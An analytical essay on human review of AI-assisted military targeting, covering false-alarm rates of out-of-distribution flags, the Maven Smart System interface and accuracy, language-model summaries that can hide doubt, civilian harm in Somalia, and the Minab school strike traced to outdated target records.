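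Rainey and colleagues rightly conclude that such flags cannot replace a measure of accuracy, but the flags were still somewhat useful. On real images taken at angles close to those in training, their four networks together labelled 84 percent of the unflagged images correctly and 67 percent of the flagged ones. A flag on such images was a reason to check the label again, though most flagged labels were correct.

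### The alarm load

The base rate affects flags in the same way as it affects nominations. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 belong to types it has never seen. A detector that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest raises

$$0.95 \times 100 + 0.10 \times 9{,}900 = 95 + 990 = 1{,}085$$

flags. Only 95 of them, about one in eleven, are true. At three minutes each, checking the flags takes 54 hours, or 34 minutes for each unfamiliar object found. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that AUROC can mislead when the two groups have different base rates, and this is an example: on the bell-curve assumption, this detector's AUROC is about 98 percent. A detector with the 84 percent that Inkawhich measured on hidden types would raise about 6,000 flags to catch the same 95 objects.

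A flagged object is still about nine times as likely as an average one to be of an unseen type, and only five of the 8,915 unflagged objects are of unseen types. With the same bell curves, a stricter threshold that allowed 1 percent false alarms would reduce the reviewers' work by cutting the total to about 172 flags, of which 73 would be true, but it would leave 27 objects of unseen types unflagged.

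Showing flags only on objects that the software nominates would probably help more. Suppose it nominates 300 of the 10,000, and 60 of those are of unseen types that it has mistaken for launchers. At the original rates, 81 nominations would carry a flag, and 57 of those flags would be correct. But the assumed detection rate may be too high here, because an unfamiliar truck that the software calls a launcher probably resembles one. If the detector caught only half of these trucks, 30 would reach the reviewer without a flag.

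None of these radar studies tested its warnings on people, so it is uncertain how reviewers would respond to so many false flags. They might begin to dismiss flags unread, or treat an unflagged nomination as cleared. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) summarises earlier findings that imperfect recognition aids can make users raise more false alarms, focus too narrowly and lose awareness of their surroundings. Those findings concern target recognition aids in general, so they suggest that unreliable flags could cause problems but do not show how many false flags reviewers would tolerate.

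Reviewers also need to know that a flag is a reason to give the label and score less weight and to look for other evidence. The flag does not show whether the object is a lawful target, because an object of an unseen type may be the enemy's new launcher or a fire engine.

### What the flag should show

A warning with no explanation, such as "unlike training data", takes up little space and works with any detection method. But the reviewer cannot tell whether the vehicle, the ground or the viewing angle is unusual, so does not know what to check. Gardony and colleagues cite an experiment in which displaying an aid's uncertainty made users' attention narrow less. In their own virtual-reality test with soldiers, however, showing an uncertain threat estimate made little difference to the overall error rate. Neither study tested a warning that an object was outside the training data.

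A warning's stated reason is more useful if the software can establish it reliably. The depression angle is the best candidate because the radar's records include it. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR with a fixed number of images and tested them at angles missing from the training data. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. He proposes that software compute the gap between the image's angle and the nearest training angle for each class the vehicle might belong to, and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

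Checking only whether the named class has training images at the viewing angle would miss a dangerous error. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and 10 did not. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those 10 types was 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when none of the 40 types had images at that angle. The networks labeled 89.5 percent of the images of those 10 types as one of the 30 covered types, while random guessing would have done so 75 percent of the time. They had apparently learned to use the angle as a clue to the class. Shaya describes these errors as confident, but he measured only the labels, not the scores.

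Suppose an army's training data include launchers from every angle but cargo trucks only from 15 degrees. The software may then identify a truck seen from 60 degrees as a launcher. The screen should display "training data include launchers at this angle but not cargo trucks", so that the reviewer knows which alternative the software was poorly trained to recognise. A note that mentioned only the launchers would be true, but it would reassure the reviewer when the identification could be wrong. Even the fuller note would not help with a vehicle type missing from the training data altogether, because the software would have no entry for that type to check.

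The software could also show the nearest training images beside the new one, since distance methods already find them. A reviewer might notice that the closest match is a launcher on open grass, seen from a much lower angle, or that the two images are alike mostly in the ground around the object. The evidence for this design is indirect. *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (Lee and Tok, 2025) reports a trial in which health workers and students made better decisions with distance-based uncertainty and similar examples than with numerical scores. Participants saw the uncertainty and the examples together, so the trial could not separate their effects.

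This design may work less well for radar images because people find them hard to read. The system also finds a nearest image even when the object is unlike anything in the training data, and a picture of a real launcher could make a wrong label more convincing. The display should therefore include the distance to the nearest image and the nearest images from the next most likely class. A reviewer checking a suspected launcher could then see whether a cargo truck in the training data matches almost as well.

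The most drastic option is to withhold the label. Inkawhich's design releases a label only when the system's top score exceeds a threshold, which keeps a doubtful "launcher" label from influencing the reviewer. The AUROC figures measure how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar vehicles, but not whether reviewers decide better without the label. On the real images in Rainey and colleagues' study, withholding would have removed two correct labels for every wrong one. In the example of 10,000 objects, analysts would have to identify 1,085 objects unaided or leave them unidentified, and commanders would need a rule that "unidentified" never counts as grounds for attack.

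These designs can work together. If the training data lack images of a likely alternative at the current angle, the software could withhold the label and give that reason, because records of the training data show the gap. If the only warning sign is an unusual internal distance, the software could keep the label but mark it as doubtful and show the nearest examples. An army would have to test this combination on its own reviewers, including how often they wrongly reject familiar targets.

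### What a flag cannot detect

All these methods compare an image, or the conditions in which the radar took it, with the training data, so they cannot reveal a change that leaves the image looking the same. A building can look much the same from the air after its use has changed, as with the school in Minab, Iran. The training data may include many similar buildings, in which case the software may find nothing unusual. A reviewer would therefore need a recent report of who uses the building, with its date and source.

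## Maven Smart System: what targeting staff see on the screen

Whether a reviewer gets such a report depends on the targeting software. The US military's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon began in 2017 to have AI search drone video for people and vehicles. The data company Palantir is the main software contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

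Much of the system is secret. The public evidence comes from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents, interviews with users, and the reporting of Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the platform. Probasco interviewed people involved and watched an exercise in June 2023, but considered details of the software inappropriate to publish. The public therefore knows more about what staff can do in Maven than about the information they see while doing it.

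### From a dot on the map to an order

In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson describes the main screen as "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots. Each dot gives the coordinates, the elevation, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. CSIS adds that computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target.

In public Pentagon demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, describes a "Target Workbench" where operators approve or disapprove targets, sequence them by priority and send orders directly to weapons systems.

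In Probasco's longer list of steps, staff in the exercises find potential targets, identify and locate them, filter them down to the lawful ones, set priorities and assign each target to a firing unit. The filtering matters most for the duty to verify, but the demonstrations that CSIS describes go straight from selecting a detection to comparing weapons. So nobody outside can tell what the screen displays during filtering. The gap doesn't show that staff skip the legal filter, because a demonstration may leave out steps that a real command requires.

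Probasco reports that the interface also changes with the user's role and clearance. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) counts the ability to build one's own displays among the defining functions of such systems. An analyst might therefore see a blurred picture and two conflicting reports, while the commander who approves the target sees only a row that reads "launcher". Unless the platform passes on the analyst's doubts, the commander decides without knowing about them.

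### Confidence, sources and reasons

Neither CSIS's description of the yellow boxes nor the published descriptions of Manson's map of dots mention a confidence score. Detection models normally compute one, so staff may be able to open it, but there is no public evidence that they routinely see it.

An early version of Maven displayed some of its uncertainty by accident. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the first models, which the military sent to Somalia, assessed each frame of drone video separately. When a model detected an object in some frames but not others, the mark on the screen flickered. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software.

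The flicker did carry information, though. A truck that the model finds in 19 of 20 frames is probably a firmer detection than one it finds in 11. If developers steady the display by showing a box whenever the model finds the object in most frames, the two trucks look the same. They could keep the box steady and print the count beside it. (A high count is no guarantee, because a shadow that resembles a truck in one frame will probably resemble one in the next.)

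The developers also had to choose whether to mark a person with a box or a blob. A blob could cover whatever the person had on their shoulder, which might be a weapon.

Maven seems to do better at showing sources. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, connected the platform to 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS says users can move between types of sensor without leaving the map. A reviewer who doubts a drone picture can therefore look for a radar image of the same spot. There is also some evidence that Maven shows dates. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, says that the potential targets the XVIII Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine in 2022 often came with a time stamp. The stamp helps if it gives the age of the evidence. A recent picture can appear beside a years-old record of who uses the building,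 a problem that became central after the strike on the school in Minab.

Most of the public evidence on what staff are told about why the software flags a target comes from one army artillery targeter. Manson describes him as sceptical at first, but he changed his mind and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he could see little about why the software had flagged them.

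It is hard to know how worrying this is, because published accounts don't make clear whether he was confirming labels or approving targets. CSIS says analysts use Maven to validate the software's labels. If each picture plainly showed a tank and he was only confirming the label, he may not have needed the software's reasons. If the software had combined a radio signal, a radar track and an old report, the picture alone would not have been enough.

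A correct label can also be dangerous. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts a case that Manson's book revealed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

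If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly identified a vehicle, but that label gave the commander no evidence about who was inside. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft once reduced its classes to "people" and "vehicles" because finer distinctions, which sometimes depended on as few as three pixels, were too hard. Reviewers need to see which classes the model can distinguish. Otherwise, they may take "person" to mean that the model has identified a fighter.

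### Sixty percent overall, thirty in snow

The accuracy figures journalists most often cite for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. Military Times describes them as Pentagon data and says that human analysts correctly identified 84 percent of objects and Maven about 60 percent, falling below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. According to a summary on the news platform Nordot, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. The figures probably concern tanks, because people who retell a story are more likely to drop such details than to add them.

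These figures are also old. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the models were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that companies then retrained them overnight. Probasco describes a regular 90-day cycle of development and testing. CSIS says that the platform has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no identification rate newer than the 60 percent figure.

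Even for 2024, the reported figure may not show what share of nominations are false. Software that finds 60 of 100 tanks would fit that figure whether it also mislabels 1 percent or 10 percent of 900 trucks as tanks. In the first case, 87 percent of its tank labels would be right, but in the second, only 40 percent would be.

Suppose instead that 60 percent is the share of labels that are right, averaged over all weather, and that accuracy in snow is 30 percent. Accuracy in other conditions would then be about 63 percent if a tenth of the test images showed snow, and 90 percent if half did. In the second case, a reviewer who knew only the average would expect 40 errors in every 100 labels whatever the weather, when there would be 70 on a snowy day and 10 on a clear one. The reviewer would check too little in snow and waste time when it was clear.

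Both summaries also give only an overall figure for human accuracy, 84 percent. People probably do worse in snow too, so the figures don't show how much a human check would add in the conditions where the software is weakest.

Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it. Other operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is good evidence that they had the authority to refuse the software's help and knew enough to use that authority. But they had to notice the problem first. A newcomer might not, particularly if snow mainly caused the software to miss tanks, since a missed tank leaves no mark on the screen.

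With a note such as "snow: 30 of 100 checked labels correct", a newcomer would know on the first day how often the labels have been correct in snow. Developers have to decide how narrow to make the conditions. With 100 checks, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Splitting those checks evenly among four sensors would leave 25 for each and double the margin to about 18 points. Developers could reasonably start with conditions already known to cause trouble, such as snow, and divide them further as results accumulate.

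Frequent retraining makes this harder, because a result from last month doesn't measure the model now in use. After an overnight update, developers could run the new version on images that analysts have already checked, provided they kept those images out of the retraining. The reviewer would then have a figure for the current model by morning.

### Under three minutes each

GZERO Media reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The claim of a fivefold increase apparently comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom CSIS cites from Manson's book. The official was describing capacity, which doesn't mean that any command has reviewed 5,000 nominations in a day. In 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps passed Ukraine 70 potential targets on some days and 267 on its busiest, according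 to Kraus.

The capacity figure still shows what would happen to review if nominations rose to match it and staffing did not. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but review nominations for a 12-hour shift, each nomination would get

$$\frac{20 \times 12 \times 60}{5{,}000} = 2.88 \text{ minutes}$$

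They would have about 14 minutes for each nomination at 1,000 a day, and 54 minutes at 267 a day. A second shift of 20 would double these times, but meals, meetings and other duties would reduce them. Army leaders have said they hope units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. At that rate, 20 people working separately would each have 72 seconds per decision.

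In under three minutes, a reviewer can compare the label with the picture and perhaps open a second sensor's feed. Finding out who has used a building over the past year usually takes longer. The Washington Post's sources said analysts took at least three minutes to vet Lavender's output.

Commanders could assign some of the staff that the software frees up to review nominations, which would allow more time for each one. Spending half an hour on each of 5,000 nominations would take about 208 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift. That is ten times the size of the present cell, but only about a tenth the size of the 2003 cell.

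They could also divide the time unevenly. If 20 reviewers spent one minute on each of 4,500 nominations, they would have almost 20 minutes for each of the other 500. But if the platform picked the 500 with the lowest confidence scores, confident errors like those in the Air Force test would get only one minute each. Picking nominations by the age of their data, or by conditions in which the model has done badly, would not depend on the model giving its errors low confidence scores.

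Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both statements may be true, but neither establishes how long a human has to examine a nomination. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or quality of judgment, but its evidence is about speed and staffing and includes no comparison of error rates.

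### What language models add

Manson told Bateman that Maven's language models speed up the steps around a decision rather than find targets in images. A former Maven technology chief told her that the models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe assistants that answer questions and work with uploaded files.

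Military Times goes further and says, without giving a source, that Anthropic's model Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. CSIS's account of the Palantir documents mentions a language-model tool for the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, but does not mention one that drafts legal justifications. The claim may be right, but it needs better support.

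Any written summary of a nomination can hide doubt about what the target is. Suppose a detector gives a vehicle a 55 percent chance of being a launcher and a 45 percent chance of being a truck, and the platform passes only the top label to the language model. The model might then write that a rocket launcher is parked beside an enemy supply route. This reads better than the detector's output but omits the 45 percent chance that the vehicle is a truck.

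Summaries can also make one piece of evidence look like several. If an analyst's note, a daily report and a target file all repeat the same detection, a language model that reads all three may write that multiple reports agree. To catch this, the reviewer needs a link from each claim to the original image or report. A justification may contain many claims to check, and even four independent claims, each 90 percent likely to be true, have only a 66 percent chance of all being true.

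Asking the model to justify a target also means asking for only one side of the case. Manson says language models tend to agree with the person asking, and GZERO Media reports that the military knows about this weakness and about hallucination but lacks sufficient fixes. One safeguard she describes is to have the model check its answer before giving it. That might catch a miscopied coordinate, but it won't reveal that the target file is out of date if the model checks its answer against the same file. Asking separately for the strongest evidence against the target would also be useful, as it would for Lavender's ratings.

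An image detector computes its confidence score from the picture, whereas a language model writes "high confidence" as part of its text. Nothing guarantees that the phrase matches the detector's score or how often the model has been right. Readers also interpret such phrases differently, so one officer may take "likely" to mean 60 percent and another 85 percent.

An army can check the phrases the same way as numerical scores. If 150 of 200 "high confidence" statements and 146 of 200 "moderate confidence" statements were right, the phrases would be almost useless to a reviewer, even if each one looked sensible in its paragraph. The screen could then show the measured rate instead of the phrase.

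CSIS's account and Manson's interviews include no such test of Maven's language models. CSIS says Claude had powered Maven's language functions until 2026, but a replacement was then on its way, and the results of a test of Claude would not carry over to it. After Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear whose models, if any, Maven would use. The screen should therefore show which model and version wrote each summary, so that reviewers don't judge a new model by an old one's record.

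### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's article, which The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars in November 2026, examines whether Maven's arrival in Somalia changed the harm to civilians. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. The article compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per 100 strikes can be calculated.

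| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

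Other changes could explain both increases. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi names these changes himself and considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

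According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, and only later found that it sometimes helped. So for part of the "after" period the software was there but apparently not in use, which is another reason for doubt.

The study therefore can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. It is weak evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer for civilians, because the figures show no improvement, though the looser rules could have hidden one.

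Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Its statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, does not address the Somali figures, and the article includes no response from the Pentagon. The military has long disputed such counts. The Intercept reported in February 2020 that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia: a woman and a child who died in an April 2018 strike. By 2026 the command had confirmed six civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which cites the Guardian. The official counts would be too small for a comparison of this kind.

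A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same period and under the same rules. Even the military may be unable to do this. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) quotes a US military spokesperson as saying that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. Because Maven already handles the steps from detection to order in one program, it could save the model version, the label, what the reviewer had on screen and what the reviewer decided. Investigators could then compare that record with what troops or monitors later found at the site.

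## The Minab school strike: source, date and history of target data

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that US databases still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility years after it had become a school.

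Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed count, cited in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), comes from Minab's prosecutor, who in early April listed 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Earlier figures were higher, with KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reporting Iranian state media's claim of at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* noted that the US government had not confirmed any toll, and quoted a journalist who said every figure came from the Iranian regime. The prosecutor's list is probably the best available because it is itemised and close to Bloomberg's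 figure, but it too comes from an official of a government at war.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The building originally belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The Los Angeles Times article describes a 2018 image showing a soccer pitch and rows marked out for assembly. The school also had a website and a years-long online presence, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation.

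In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases, passed the building's data to CENTCOM with a code marking it as a military target.

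Someone could still have corrected the entry in the weeks before the war. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, says that analysts had too little time to update thousands of records. They updated moving targets and sites that threatened US forces first, and fixed facilities last. Some records were more than ten years old. Both databases displayed warnings that entries needed revalidation, and a senior officer had to approve each target before it joined a strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings to save time, and two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

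Another step, called target vetting, is optional and checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether CENTCOM requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff had worked from satellite images about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. But commercial images showed the walls and the soccer pitch in 2018, so images from early 2019 should have shown them too. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or they showed a school that nobody recognised. A date beside the images would have alerted a reviewer only to the first problem.

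### Old records or Maven?

Early reporting mostly cleared AI of blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed those who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and maintain target lists. The base was a "deliberate" target, meaning that planners chose it in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

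On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it, Military Times reports. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) instead raised the preselected target lists, complaining that the school had appeared on lists of verified targets.

According to Bloomberg's September investigation, the best account so far, the site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff had once spent hours preparing such lists, but much of that work now took several minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was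 no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible. People created the military classification and failed to correct it, and some of the staff who could have caught the mistake apparently thought the software would catch it. There is no public evidence that Maven or any other AI system classified the school as a military building.

Some of these claims are better established than others. Satellite images and the school's website show that the building was openly a school. The claim that the DIA's data were out of date comes from anonymous officials, but several news organisations heard it from their own sources, and it fits the images. The claims about bypassed warnings and over-reliance on Maven come from fewer people. The Pentagon's report could settle them, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. However, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold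 report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that Pentagon leaders intended to withhold it until after the elections.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission also found that the US had failed in its duty to verify the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence.

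### Right building, wrong function

The missiles apparently hit the building that the planners had selected. Image-recognition software could have correctly matched a new picture of the building to the one on file with 99 percent confidence. The error was about who was using the building. That information came from the database, so a confidence score for the image match would not have covered it.

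The chance that such a building is still military is the chance that it is the right building multiplied by the chance that its recorded function still holds. Imagine that 1 percent of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. After ten years, $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 percent, would still be military. With a 99 percent match, the combined probability is

$$0.99 \times 0.90 \approx 0.89$$

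In a file of 1,000 such records, about 96 would state the wrong function, and every one of them could carry a match score of 99 percent. A calibration check would find nothing wrong with the scores, because they really would be right 99 times in 100 about what they measure. (The 1 percent rate is invented. An army could estimate the real one by re-examining a random sample of its old records.)

A model trained to judge a building's function might have done better, because it could have recognised a playground and given "naval facility" a low score. Albergotti's sources said reviewers who noticed an anomaly could ask for computer-vision software to compare new and old satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Both methods require someone to supply a recent image.

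In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. The CIA wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and, working partly from outdated maps, concluded that the embassy was that headquarters. The CIA had the wrong location for its intended target, whereas the planners of the Minab strike had the right location but were wrong about what the building was used for. In both cases, people later in the process trusted the target data they received. The New York Times reports that military planners in 1999 assumed the intelligence agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

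The Decoder reports that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, so the problem of old records predates Maven.

### What the record could have shown

Six pieces of information could have exposed the error at Minab. The target file is secret, so the entries below are illustrations, based on public reporting where possible.

| Field | Possible entry | What a reviewer could have done |
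|---|---|---|
| Image date | Picture on file is seven years old | Open a recent picture |
| Last review of function | None for over ten years | Treat "naval facility" as a historical description |
| Reviewer | Name of the analyst and office | Ask what the analyst examined |
| Basis for the stated function | Building stands inside the base's walls | Check whether it still does |
| Unresolved notes | 2019: analyst reports changes to the site | Hold the target until someone answers the note |
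| Conflicts with public maps | Public sources list a school here | Find out whether the school is still open |

The image date would have been easy to show, and a recent image would have made a large difference. According to Harici, satellite images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the schoolyard. But a recent image can also make an old record look current. If Maven had placed a picture from the previous week beside the words "naval facility", a reviewer might have assumed that someone had confirmed the label too. The display therefore needs to date the site's function separately from the image.

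The date of the last review could also mislead, since staff had reviewed the building several times. An analyst who checks the coordinates and saves the record may reset the date without checking who uses the building. A better entry would be "coordinates checked 2024; function last checked 2013". The reviewer's name also helps, because a colleague can ask what the check covered. If the reviewer has left, the name of the office may be more useful.

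The basis for the stated function is probably the most valuable field when nobody has yet noticed a problem. If an entry reads "naval facility because it stands inside the base's walls" rather than just "naval facility", the reviewer has a fact to check, and a single recent picture would have shown that it was no longer true. The DIA's reason for the classification has not been published, but if the agency inferred the function from the building's position, this field would also have shown that.

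The 2019 note would have been more direct, but staff could see it only if the two systems were connected. Even without a full connection, the database could have displayed "analyst notes held in another system: not searched". The reviewer would then have known that someone might have raised a concern even though no warning appeared.

Some CENTCOM staff apparently made that kind of mistake about Maven, taking the absence of a flag as reassurance, although Palantir says identifying deficiencies in the data is not its responsibility. A screen should therefore show whether the software searched for conflicts and found one, searched and found none, or did not search. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many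 it misses, or whether it can read notes like the one from 2019.

Comparing the records with public maps would have taken little effort. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets against services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. The maps can also be wrong, since a school may have closed or an enemy could list a barracks as a school to protect it. A mismatch is a good reason to look again, but it doesn't establish what the building is.

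### How intelligence agencies describe sources

American intelligence agencies already have rules for conveying much of this information. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The factors it lists include the information's age, whether it is still current, and possible deception by an adversary. Directive 206, on sourcing, requires citations in analytic products. It also provides for source descriptors, which are short accounts of a source's strengths and weaknesses, and for a summary statement that assesses the sources as a whole.

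Directive 203 also gives numerical ranges for words of probability, including 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely." Under the directive, analysts should not combine such a word with a statement of their confidence in the same sentence, because the two describe different things. A single number on a screen therefore cannot express both. For example, an analyst might judge it very likely that the Minab building was military, but have low confidence in that judgment because the evidence was ten years old.

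The directives cover finished analytic products, such as written assessments. A target record may begin as a paragraph with citations and caveats and end up as coordinates and a code for "military". CENTCOM's staff could have worked from that code without seeing the paragraph. Applying the directives to targeting software would mean keeping the source description with the code at every step from the DIA to the approving officer.

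NATO forces also grade individual reports with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability cannot be judged), and the numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (truth cannot be judged). Separate grades are useful because a source's general reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

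However, the grade does not include a date. An informant with an excellent record might have reported in 2012 that the Guard's navy used the building, and other sources might have confirmed it. The report would have been correctly graded A1 and would still carry that grade in 2026, although it describes how the building was used in 2012.

Machine-generated products need another kind of label. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery to the military, said in 2025 that it had begun circulating some products made without any human involvement. If these are labeled as such, readers know that no analyst has checked them for mistakes. At Minab, a label showing whether a person or a machine had made the record would have been irrelevant or even misleading, because people had made it and the problem was its age. A busy officer might have trusted it more if it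 had been marked "human-reviewed".

### Two reports or one

A reviewer also needs to know whether several reports share a source. Suppose a building has a 10 percent chance of being a military target before any reports arrive. An informant then reports officers going in and out, and such a report is five times as likely if the building is a target as if it is not. A second report, from another agency, is equally strong evidence.

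The calculation is simplest with odds. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the odds by its strength:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 5 \times 5 = \frac{25}{9}$$

Odds of 25 to 9 are a probability of 25/34, or about 74 percent. But if the second agency merely repeated the same informant, its report adds nothing, and the reviewer should count the evidence once:

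$$\frac{1}{9} \times 5 = \frac{5}{9}$$

That is a probability of 5/14, or about 36 percent, so the building is probably not a target. It probably would be if the second report were independent instead of a copy. The error grows with each copy counted as independent, and a reviewer who counted three copies of the report that way would arrive at 93 percent.

Reports can also overlap in part. If a second analyst studies the same photograph and reaches the same conclusion, the first is less likely to have misread it, but their agreement doesn't show whether the photograph is old. The second opinion might multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 5, which would give a probability of 45 percent.

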